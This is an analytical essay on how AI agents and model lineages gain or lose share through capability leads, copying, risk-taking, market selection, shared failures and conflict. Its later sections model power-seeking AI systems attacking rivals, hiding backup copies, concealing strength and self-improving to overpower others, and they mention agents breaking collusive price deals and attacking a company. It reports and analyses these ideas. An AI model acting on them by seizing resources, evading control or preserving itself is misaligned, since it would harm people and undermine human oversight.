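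A follower that is cheaper to run may not be at a disadvantage. On cyber tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices. If a client paid $20 per task, an agent running GLM-5.2 would make a profit of $13.88 on each, nearly three times as much as one running Opus 4.6. The leader would earn more only on tasks that the follower can't do reliably.

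### Changes of lead

The leading developers also overtake one another. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of lead up to June 2026. The models that have led since GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures count leads by model rather than by company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company's 194 days in the lead are counted as two short leads. Epoch AI also counts a change of lead however small the difference in score. In its June data, GPT-5.5 Pro is the sole leader with 161.3 points, although Claude Fable 5 has 161.0 and the uncertainty on each score is several points. Counting only clear differences between companies would give fewer and longer leads.

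*Are open models catching up*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle behind these changes. A leading developer makes a major advance, such as models that reason before they answer, and pulls ahead. Others then work out how it was done and close the gap, until the next advance. If this is right, an average lag can mislead, because the gap will be larger just after an advance than a year later.

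Short leads can still add up if one side wins more of them. A ten-point growth advantage that lasts seven weeks makes the leader about 17% larger relative to its rival. If one developer won ten such leads and its rival won seven, the first would end up 1.6 times as large as the second.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn some methods from published research, and they can learn from a successful product that a method is worth finding. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. But a rival that learned every detail of a new model on launch day would still have to train its own,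 so if training took three months, copying the model would take at least that long.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and researchers at different companies talk. This helps both followers and leaders, because researchers also move from followers to leaders, where pay can be higher. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also read the papers and download the models that open developers publish. If both sides learn equally from each other, the gap between them stays the same.

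Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, favours followers more clearly, because the follower pays only for those outputs and not for developing the original model. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones using about four billion tokens. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

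The copies are imperfect, especially when they are small. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, solves 79.8% of problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solves 72.6%, one with 7 billion 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. A leader can slow copying by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers.

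Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar capability with several times less computing power. That saving would not make up for the tenfold difference in computing power between many open developers and the leaders. The estimate is tentative because it combines studies that measured savings in different ways. Leaders may also start to pull away as their models speed up their research.

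The owner of an agent can skip all of this by renting the leader's model. If a ten-point advantage comes only from using a better model, and a rival switches to the same one after a week, the first owner ends up only about 2% ahead. Leads between owners can therefore disappear in days even when leads between developers last for months. Renting doesn't erode the developer's own lead, because the developer collects the rival's fees and its lineage gains another customer. Owners with a weaker agent may also not realise they have a reason to switch, as Project Deal showed.

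### What copying leaves behind

A rival can match a leader's model and still have far less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, combined. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware released an equally good model, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. If both then grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay at about ten to one.

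Customers don't automatically follow capability either. In 2025, most use on OpenRouter stayed with closed models even though open ones were much cheaper. A new rival also needs time to earn a comparable reputation. This may be changing, at least for routine work. The chief executive of Kong, a software company, told Axios that use of open models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading models were too expensive, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

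Private data is harder still to copy. A company whose agent has handled a client's accounts for two years has records of which invoices go wrong and why. A rival can rent the same model but not those records, which grow with each year of work. The company may have won the client because its agent was more capable, but the records can let it keep the client after rivals catch up.

A brief lead can therefore produce a permanent gain in resources. In the opening example, if returns to scale are constant, the leader keeps its 64% of the combined resources after its advantage is gone. Sytsma's conditions for a durable lead concern the case where the extra resources also make the next advance possible.

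Scarcity can also protect the gain. Suppose chip factories have sold their output for the next two years, and the leader, which had more money when orders opened, bought 64% of it. The rival may match the leader's model a month later, but it can't buy more chips at the factory price until the contracts expire. To get more computing hardware before then, it would have to rent it, possibly from the leader.

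But early buyers get less computation for their money. If better chips increase the computation a dollar buys by 40% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a rival that buys four months later gets about 12% more per dollar.

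## Luck, risk and shared failures

Variation in an agent's returns from year to year slows its growth. Suppose a bold agent is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 30% each year. Its average return is 10%, but a good year and a bad year together multiply its resources by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, which is growth of only about 2.5% a year. A careful agent that is equally likely to gain 16% or lose 4% has an average return of 6%, yet it grows by about 5.5% a year.

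Long-run growth depends on expected log growth, the average of the logarithm of the growth factor. A common approximation, which works best when the swings are small, is:

growth rate ≈ average return − ½ × variance of returns

The standard deviation is 40% for the bold agent and 10% for the careful one, so the variances are 0.16 and 0.01. Subtracting half the variance gives approximate growth of 2% (10 − 8) for the bold agent and 5.5% (6 − 0.5) for the careful one.

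| | Bold agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10% | 6% |
| Average resources after 20 years, from a start of 1 | 6.73 | 3.21 |
| Median resources after 20 years | 1.63 | 2.93 |
| Chance of having less than at the start | 41% | 0.6% |

A few very lucky runs raise the bold agent's average, and only a quarter of its runs reach it. A leaderboard that ranks agents by average final balance, as Andon Labs' does, would tend to put the bold agent first, although the careful agent usually ends up richer.

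### How much to stake

An agent can often choose its risk by choosing how much to stake. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to stake whatever fraction of one's resources gives the highest expected log growth. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, with a probability p of winning, growth per bet is:

growth = p × log(1 + stake) + (1 − p) × log(1 − stake)

*On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives the best stake as 2p − 1, which is twice the amount by which p exceeds one half. It contrasts this with maximising average wealth, which requires anyone with the slightest edge to stake as much as possible every time and almost certainly ends in ruin.

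| Stake, as a share of resources | Growth per bet if right 55% of the time | Growth per bet if right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 0.88% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 1.50% |
| 20% | −0.01% | 2.01% |
| 40% | −4.48% | −0.24% |

A better forecaster who stakes too much can fall behind a worse one. An agent that is right 60% of the time but stakes 40% of its capital on each even-money bet slowly loses money, while one that is right 55% of the time and stakes 10% grows. *On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) proves that every such bet has a threshold stake above which a bettor with an edge is almost certain to be ruined. The threshold is about 39% for the better forecaster and 20% for the weaker one.

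*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) gives the strongest argument for the Kelly criterion. If two bettors face the same bets forever and only one follows it, the ratio of that bettor's wealth to the other's grows without limit, with probability one. But *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) points out that this result requires conditions nobody can meet in practice, and that most bettors use modified versions of the criterion. For example, the bettor has to know the probability of winning. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time but believes it is 60% will stake 20% and gain nothing.

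Staking less than the Kelly amount slows growth surprisingly little. *Exploring Classic Quantitative Strategies* (2022) credits the mathematician Edward Thorp with observing that half the Kelly stake gives about three quarters of the return with half the volatility. In the table, halving the better forecaster's stake from 20% to 10% lowers its growth from 2.01% to 1.50%.

Language models often know the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, but fail to follow it. *KellyBench* (2026) had models bet through the 2023/24 season of English football's Premier League. Every model lost money on average, and average losses ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Six of 25 runs ended with no money left. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly criterion but never used it when placing bets. The Kelly stake is zero when a bettor has no edge over the bookmaker, so better staking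 would have limited these losses but could not have produced a profit unless the models had an edge.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), another betting experiment, treats staking as a separate skill from forecasting. It compared four models over the tournament's 104 matches. Grok's stakes rose with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85). Gemini bet close to the maximum almost regardless of its confidence, averaging $84 out of a possible $100. Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident, mainly on bets against the bookmaker's odds, and was the only one of the four to lose money overall. One tournament is too little to rank the models, but how an agent sizes its bets evidently affects its growth, and a forecasting score doesn't measure that.

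### How slowly luck averages out

Luck can hide a real growth advantage for decades. Suppose one agent grows two percentage points a year faster than another on average, and the difference in their growth rates varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected lead grows in proportion to time and the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of time, so the two become equal after 100 years, at 200 points each on a log scale.

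| Years | Chance that the better agent is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

The number of years before the expected lead equals one standard deviation is the ratio of the noise to the advantage, squared, which here is (20/2)² = 100. Halving the noise would reduce this to 25 years. An agent that makes thousands of small, unrelated sales will therefore show its quality much sooner than one that makes a few large bets.

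Chance matters most when a type is rare. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single mutant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of taking over a large population. Such a mutant leaves 1.01 offspring on average, but the actual number varies, and there is a 36% chance that it leaves none. Even if it has offspring, they face nearly the same risk. Haldane found that the chance of escaping extinction is about twice the advantage. (Krug's formula gives 1% because it describes a population in which one individual at a time reproduces or dies, which makes the number of offspring vary more.)

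If small start-ups faced similar odds, about 50 of them would have to launch a slightly better agent for one to succeed.

### Do markets favour accurate forecasters?

Economists have long debated whether markets overcome this noise and move wealth to the people who decide best. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whether through skill or luck, and that they need only outdo their actual rivals. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could assume firms maximise profits, because selection removes those that don't.

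Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review the later research and conclude that both the argument for firms and the similar one for investors need qualifying. A firm that maximises expected profit may not survive. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that owners who maximise expected dividends will withdraw any money above a certain level, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts each of their firms. Prices also change as firms grow and shrink, which can make an inefficient firm more profitable than an efficient one for a while. Blume and Easley found in earlier work that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones this way.

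The case for selection is much stronger among traders who bet on the same events. Suppose one security pays $1 if an event happens and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Each trader divides all its wealth between the two according to its own forecast, which is the Kelly criterion for this market. The price of each security is then the average forecast, weighted by wealth. After the event, each trader's share of the wealth changes as follows:

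new share = old share × probability the trader gave to what happened / average probability

This is the replicator equation with the forecast as the growth factor. If the event happens 60% of the time, a trader who forecasts 60% outgrows one who forecasts 50% by 2.01 percentage points per bet. Against a trader who forecasts 55%, the gap is 0.51 points, so halving the error cuts the gap to about a quarter.

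Growth in this market is therefore proportional to the log score rather than to a forecaster's error in percentage points. The log score is a standard measure of forecasting that averages the logarithm of the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened. The difference between two traders' log scores equals the difference in their growth rates. Few tests of capability have such a direct link to growth, and this one holds only if every trader reinvests the same share and bets in this way.

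Later work showed that accurate traders also win in more realistic settings if markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome. According to Blume and Easley's survey, Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) found that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those who do survive. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended this to a wide class of economies, in which survival depends on beliefs and patience but not on attitudes to risk.

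Their reasoning is clearest over a long series of events. A trader who believes each event has a 50% chance of success thinks a 60% success rate is practically impossible, so it sells its claims on that outcome cheaply. The accurate trader buys them and owns nearly everything when about 60% of the events succeed.

### How wrong beliefs can win

An earlier model led to almost the opposite conclusion. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) found that traders who misjudge how much returns vary can be nearly certain to end up with a high share of the wealth.

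Underestimating risk can help a trader grow faster, because a trader who judges risk correctly may still stake too little to maximise growth. Suppose two traders are each right 60% of the time and would grow fastest by staking 20% of their capital on each bet. They dislike risk equally, but the first judges it correctly and stakes 5%, while the second underestimates it and stakes 10%. The first grows by 0.88% per bet and the second by 1.50%. If the second underestimated the risk so much that it staked 40%, it would lose money.

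De Long and colleagues assumed that the mistaken traders do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that if these traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes and accurate traders could profit from them. The objection is weaker when the traders are small, such as AI agents trading with a few thousand dollars.

Accurate traders can also lose when markets are incomplete. Optimists may push an asset's price so high that an accurate trader sees little point in saving. It sensibly spends its money instead, and its share of wealth shrinks. Markets for most business risks are incomplete. An agent may correctly predict that its rival's customers will leave next year, but it can't buy a security that pays out when they do.

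Good information also costs money. Blume and Easley's survey cites a model in which informed traders pay for their information, and uninformed traders remain in the market. For AI agents, part of this expense is computing power. An agent that spends heavily on analysing a company may gain little over one that spends nothing and relies on the market price, if that price already reflects other agents' analysis.

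*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that either of two learning programs can do better than the other, depending on what they know at the start. One is a Bayesian learner, which has a list of possible market models and gives more weight to those that predict well. The other is a no-regret learner, which assumes nothing about how the market works and adjusts its investments to avoid falling far behind the best fixed strategy in hindsight. This shortfall, measured in log wealth, is called regret.

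If the Bayesian's list includes the true model, its regret stays bounded and the no-regret learner eventually loses its whole share. The no-regret learner's disadvantage per round shrinks towards zero, but its total disadvantage grows without limit. Suppose the two start with equal wealth and the total disadvantage is the logarithm of the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the no-regret learner is losing only about 0.1% per round but has a thousandth of its rival's wealth. Harris's example of two lines of descent involves the same kind of disadvantage.

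If the true model is not among those the Bayesian considers, however, even a tiny error drives its share of wealth toward zero. It can also lose heavily if the market changes and a model it had practically ruled out becomes true. Easley and colleagues suggest giving every model a small minimum weight, which lets the learner recover with little loss. The fastest learner in a stable market may therefore be a poor choice for a changing one.

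### Six models trading real money

Nof1, an AI company, began a public trading contest called Alpha Arena in October 2025. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 of real money and traded cryptocurrencies under the same instructions for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances that Nof1's founder published.

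| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together they lost about 30% of their money. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, so the published figures differ slightly.)

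The order of these results is almost no evidence of which models are more skilled. *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money about a week before the end. It compares the models with simulated random trading in the same assets, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. At that high point, random trading did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. If that figure applies to one trader, at least one of six independent random traders would do as well 47% of the time. By the end, none of the models had done better than chance would predict.

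A longer contest would help, but it might have to be much longer. Suppose the difference between two models' daily returns has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the better model has an advantage of half a point a day. Its expected lead would take 400 days to equal one standard deviation of the cumulative difference. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that AI trading contests tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money. Nof1 planned a second season in which the models could search the web and think for longer.

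The results also varied between contests. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a live currency-trading test. After six weeks, DeepSeek had lost the most, 15.1%, although it had come second in Alpha Arena. Qwen came first again, with a gain of almost 10%. Its second win could reflect skill, but HKU names eight models in its results, so a model with no skill would have had roughly a one-in-eight chance of coming first.

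Neither contest tests whether money moves from weak traders to strong ones. The agents' accounts were tiny compared with the markets they traded in, so their gains and losses came mostly from traders outside the contest. An agent could have beaten every other agent and still lost money.

### Copies that fail together

An owner can reduce the effect of luck by running many copies of an agent and pooling their earnings. Suppose 100 copies of the bold agent each have an average return of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 40%, and the owner redistributes the money equally among them every year. If their returns are independent, the standard deviation of the pooled return is 4%, and the approximation gives growth of 9.9% a year instead of 2%.

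Copies that share weights tend to make the same mistakes, which removes much of this benefit. If the correlation between any two copies' results is 0.5, the pool grows by about 6% a year, and if all copies always rise and fall together, it grows by 2%. A mix of weaker models, each with an average return of 8% and the same standard deviation, would grow by 7.9% if their results were independent. So an owner could do better by running a variety of weaker agents than by running only copies of the best one.

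Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model how shared failures affect which AI lineages grow. A generation in their model is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from three months to a year. In each generation, there is a probability p that an event such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown disables every copy in a lineage at once. The copies then need restoring before they can reproduce.

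In a normal generation, a copy that keeps all its earnings pays for m new copies. A copy that provides a service to people gives up a fraction c of this. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-serving one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their help. Each restored copy gives rise to hH copies in the next generation, and every copy adds hA through the lineage's own means of recovery. If a share f of the lineage's copies are helpful, its expected log growth per generation is:

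growth rate = p × log[hA + hH × (1 − s + f × (2s − 1))] + (1 − p) × log[m × (1 − c × f)]

The first part covers failures, where being helpful pays, and the second covers normal times, where it costs. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures happen in 5% of generations, helping costs 10% of earnings, people restore only helpful copies, and the lineage can't restore itself. With m = 2 and hH = 1, the results are:

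| Share of helpful copies | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, failure | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | Dies out |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The entirely self-serving lineage grows fastest in normal times and has the highest average growth factor (1.90, compared with 1.83 for the half-helpful one), but it disappears at the first failure. Helping acts as insurance, so the half-helpful lineage wins in the long run.

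Lo and Zhao do not vary capability between lineages, but we can use their formula to compare a capability advantage with this insurance. A lineage with 10% helpful copies would need to earn 4.4% more in normal times to keep up with the lineage with 50%. No increase in earnings would save the lineage with no helpful copies.

Two conditions have to hold for any helpful behaviour to spread this way. People must direct their help accurately enough:

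s > [(1 − p) × c × (1 + hA/hH) + p] / [(1 − p) × c + 2p]

And the lineage must depend enough on people:

hA/hH < (2s − 1) × p / [(1 − p) × c] − (1 − s)

In the example, people would have to be more than 74% accurate for helpful behaviour to persist, even if the lineage couldn't restore itself. With perfect accuracy, the behaviour would still disappear once the lineage's own capacity for recovery reached 53% of what people provide. If failures happened in only 2% of generations, these thresholds would be 86% and 20%.

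People might not judge models accurately, since they may prefer one that flatters them to one that serves them well. Agents' dependence on people may not last either. Lo and Zhao find that once spending on backup systems provides more protection than spending on helpful services, the best strategy is to spend only on backups. As an agent's copies multiply, they may also have to share a limited amount of human help.

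The insurance works only if a lineage's copies fail together but decide independently whether to help. Copies with the same weights may well decide alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case where all copies of a lineage make the same choice in each generation. The lineage then can't mix the two kinds of behaviour, so either complete helpfulness or complete selfishness wins. By their formula, complete helpfulness wins in the example only if the lineage's own capacity for recovery is below 16% of what people provide.

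Selection may also be too slow to matter. In three of the simulated cases, the median time for a population to get close to its best mix was between 600 and 2,200 generations. Even at three months per generation, 600 generations take 150 years, and developers could redesign their models many times before then.

Nobody knows how often such failures happen, either. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures that would eliminate every copy that wasn't restored. When they sampled 400,000 parameter combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-restoration, only 7.9% favoured any helpful behaviour. They warn that this figure is not a real-world probability.

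These calculations also assume that people give helpful copies no extra rewards in normal times, but customers already pay for useful work every day. In the full model, if such rewards give helpful copies an advantage at least as large as the disadvantage of helping, a completely helpful lineage grows fastest no matter how rare failures are.

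## Attack, defence and coalitions

Agents can also gain share by taking a rival's resources or disabling it. Copying can erode a lead, as in the strategy-stealing assumption, but only if the slower side survives long enough to copy. If the leader can disable its rivals first, even a small or brief lead may be enough to win everything. But rivals that expect an attack can prepare for it, and several weaker agents can ally against a stronger one.

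### What a lead is worth in a fight

Economists describe fights with a contest success function, which turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. In a common version, a side with strength a facing a rival with strength b wins with probability:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The number m measures how decisive strength is. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) applies functions of this kind to lawsuits, strikes and crime as well as war.

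| m | Chance of winning with a 10% advantage | Chance with a 20% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 99.6% |

When m is 1, fighting gives the stronger side no expected gain. An agent with 10% more resources than its rival holds 52.4% of the combined total, and if the two fight for everything, it has a 52.4% chance of winning it all. The stronger side gains on average when m is above 1, and the weaker side does when m is below 1.

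The formula can also describe how two sides divide a prize. Suppose two agents repeatedly put everything they have into competing for a market of fixed size, and p is each agent's share. Every round then raises the ratio between them to the power m. If m is 2, a ratio of 1.1 grows to 1.21 after one round and 21 after five. If m is 0.5, it shrinks to 1.003 after five rounds.

In an auction, m is effectively infinite, because the highest bidder gets everything however small the winning margin. A contest made up of many small fights also tends to have a high m, because luck averages out. Suppose the stronger agent has a 52.4% chance of winning each fight, and whoever wins the most fights wins the contest. With 101 independent fights, its chance of winning the contest is 68%, which corresponds to an m of about 8. With 1,001 fights, its chance is 93%, which corresponds to an m of about 28.

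Strength is less decisive when the loser has somewhere to hide. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, expects the formula above to fit open battlefields where both sides are well informed and weapons stay effective. Where there are refuges, poor information or exhaustion, he proposes a formula based on the difference in strength instead of the ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (a − b)))

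Here k plays the role of m. Even a side that does not fight keeps something, because the victor can't find and seize everything. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side spends about 66 on fighting and gets 93% of the prize, while the second does best by spending nothing and keeping 7%. An AI agent with hidden backup copies might be in a position similar to the second side's.

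The difference formula also makes a constant percentage lead more valuable as both sides grow. With the same k, an agent with 11 units of strength beats one with 10 about 51% of the time. At 110 against 100 its chance is 60%, and at 1,100 against 1,000 it is 98%.

Even a strong favourite takes a large risk by staking everything on a fight. When m is 30, an agent with a 10% advantage over each of ten rivals survives fighting them all in turn only 57% of the time. An agent maximising its expected log growth would never accept such a fight, because no gain makes up for a chance of ending with nothing.

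### Attacking before a rival is ready

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest that depends on timing. Two power-seeking AI systems develop one after the other, and each could eventually far surpass people. An attack permanently disables a rival that has not completed its defence, and does nothing to one that has. The leader therefore prevails if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

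Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself. Lag time is how long after the leader the rival began. In the model, both systems take the same time to develop, so development time does not appear in the formula.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag time is 60, attack time 6 and defence time 3. If the unit is days, the leader attacks six days after it finishes developing, but its rival can't begin a defence until day 60. In the other example, the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defence takes three, so the rival is safe by day 18 and the attack on day 30 fails. After allowing for some uncertainty in each time, they put the leader's chance of prevailing at almost 100% in the first example and 0.3% in the second.

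Growth here is far from proportional to capability. Without the uncertainty, a leader in the second example would gain nothing by cutting its attack time from 30 days to 19, but would win everything by cutting it to 17.

The median time a model leads Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. If rival systems were that far behind an attacker and then needed three days to prepare a defence, they would survive any attack that took more than 52 days. But the index measures test performance, and the system that scores highest may not be the first that is able to attack.

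The model also makes the strong assumptions that there are only two systems, that both know which one is ahead, that the leader attacks as soon as it can while the rival only defends, and that neither can bargain. Its assumption of equal development times is also doubtful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that making a system safe might put it at a disadvantage. If safety work added 20 days to the rival's development in the second example, its defence would be ready on day 38, too late to stop the attack.

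In a later version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to benefit. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 80 and a failed attack at 0. It then attacks if its chance of success is above 80%. If other systems would punish a failed attack by refusing to trade, lowering the value of failure to −200, the leader attacks only if its chance is above about 93%. The threat of punishment would therefore deter a leader that was 92% sure of winning.

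Two sides could often avoid the losses of a fight by agreeing how to divide the resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AI systems would manage this, and cite the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why bargaining fails. Each side may misrepresent its strength, or be unable to promise credibly to keep the agreement. A leader that accepted resources in exchange for peace would become stronger and could still attack later, so its rival has little reason to hand them over.

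More systems make total victory harder, because the leader has to defeat every one. If its chance against each is 92% and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all five in a group of five is 66%. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues the opposite, that if such systems spread widely, the first to attack will probably win by hiding and improving its own intelligence. The two views partly concern different probabilities, since wide spread could make each attack less likely to succeed but make at least one attack more likely. If each of ten systems independently had a 5% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 40%. The remaining disagreement is about whether an attacker could hide for long enough to overpower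 everyone else.

### When investment favours the defender

Attack and defence times depend partly on how much each side invests. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of hacking and ground invasions (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019), growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In the hacking model, attacker and defender search the same software for flaws, and neither's discoveries affect the other's. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses:

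usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

The table applies this to software with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable by an equally good attacker | Usable by an attacker that finds 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the better attacker's advantage is proportional to its lead in finding flaws. Once the defender has found every flaw, that lead gives no advantage. But a defender that has found 90% of the flaws may still be in danger, because an attack can succeed with only a few. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used only four unknown flaws.

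The result in the last row may also be unattainable in practice, because the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favours the defender. A defender that runs the same AI model as its attacker could therefore find and fix many of the flaws the attacker would use. If the attacker has a more capable model, the defender might miss flaws that its own model can't find however long it searches.

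The invasion model works in a similar way. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, each side can fit at most one unit of troops at each, and only the attacking troops in excess of twice the defender's local strength get through. If each side has one unit, the defender spreads its unit evenly and the attacker sends its unit to one place. It meets a tenth of a unit there, so 0.8 units get through. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every place, and nothing gets through.

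Defence catches up in these models only if full protection at any one place stops an attack there and the defender can protect every place at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, because the defending missiles would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, five missiles get through on average when each side fires ten, and 50 get through when each side fires 100.

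These models describe only how well each side's investments work, not whether anyone attacks. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that the effects of a given balance depend mostly on strategy and politics, and that defensive technology can be destabilising. For example, a missile shield may let its owner attack without fearing retaliation.

Defence also uses resources that an agent could have spent on growth. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (2025) models this choice formally and finds that defenders may spend more on the conflict than the attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring attacks is expensive and any wars are large. If an agent that grows by 11% a month had to spend 1.5% of its resources each month on security, its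 growth would fall to 9.5%. It would then lose share to a rival growing by 10% a month that nobody thought worth attacking.

### Joining forces against a leader

Weaker agents can respond to a visible lead by pooling their resources. Hirshleifer gives a version of the contest success function for any number of sides, in which each side's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all sides' strengths, each raised to the power m. The table applies this formula to a leader with 110 units of strength and three rivals with 100 each.

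| m | Leader's chance if the rivals fight separately | Leader's chance if they pool their strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 0.004% |
| 30 | 85.3% | Practically zero |

The more decisive strength is, the more the leader gains from fighting its rivals separately, and the more the rivals gain from uniting. A leader is safe from a united opposition only when it is stronger than all the others combined. If four agents start with equal strength, and one grows by 11% a month while the others grow by 10%, the leader takes about ten years to reach half of the total, so the others have until then to act together. At the strengths in the table, the three rivals are more likely than not to win even if they can use only slightly more than 37% of their combined strength.

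But each member is tempted to leave the fighting to the others, so a coalition can fail even though every member wants it to succeed. When m is 10 and one of the three rivals stays out, the leader's chance rises only to 0.25%, but if two stay out, it rises to 72.2%.

States have often formed alliances against a dominant power, with mixed results. Scholars of international relations call this balancing. Napoleon defeated three successive coalitions between 1805 and 1809 before a fourth forced him to abdicate in 1814. In 1805, he trapped an Austrian army at Ulm before its Russian allies could reach it. In the terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the time allies take to assemble adds to the defence time. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC, after earlier alliances against it had broken up.

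A coalition of AI agents could fail for the same reasons. The leader might strike before its rivals had agreed on a plan, or offer one of them a better deal to stay out. Members might also break their promises, as AI agents have done with price agreements in simulated markets. They may also hold back because the strongest of them could become the next threat once the leader is gone.

A coalition can't form against a lead that goes unnoticed, as one did in Project Deal, and a leader that expected opposition would have a reason to hide its strength. Pooling resources also doesn't always make rivals more capable. If the leader can find a software flaw that none of its rivals' models can, running more copies of those models may not help.

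### Refusing trade and calling for help

Agents can also oppose a leader by refusing to trade with it. Suppose an agent earns 22% a month and reinvests half, so it grows by 11%. If customers and suppliers who account for a tenth of its earnings stop dealing with it, its growth falls to 9.9%, and a rival growing at 10% now grows faster. This works only if the agent can't easily find other partners. Everyone who joins the boycott also gives up profitable trade, so each is still tempted to leave it to others.

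Appealing to an enforcer avoids much of this problem. A court, a regulator or the company that runs a marketplace already has the power to act, so the weaker agents don't have to assemble that power themselves. The enforcer still has to detect the offence and be strong enough to stop the offender. It may also do nothing about a leader that is more capable but has broken no rule.

There is hardly any direct evidence of how AI agents behave in such contests. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol appealed to an enforcer about Opus 5, but it was complaining about a price cut, not about a dominant agent. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which shows that agents can attack a real company together. But that was not a fight between competing lineages, so it does not show how much a 10% lead would help in one.

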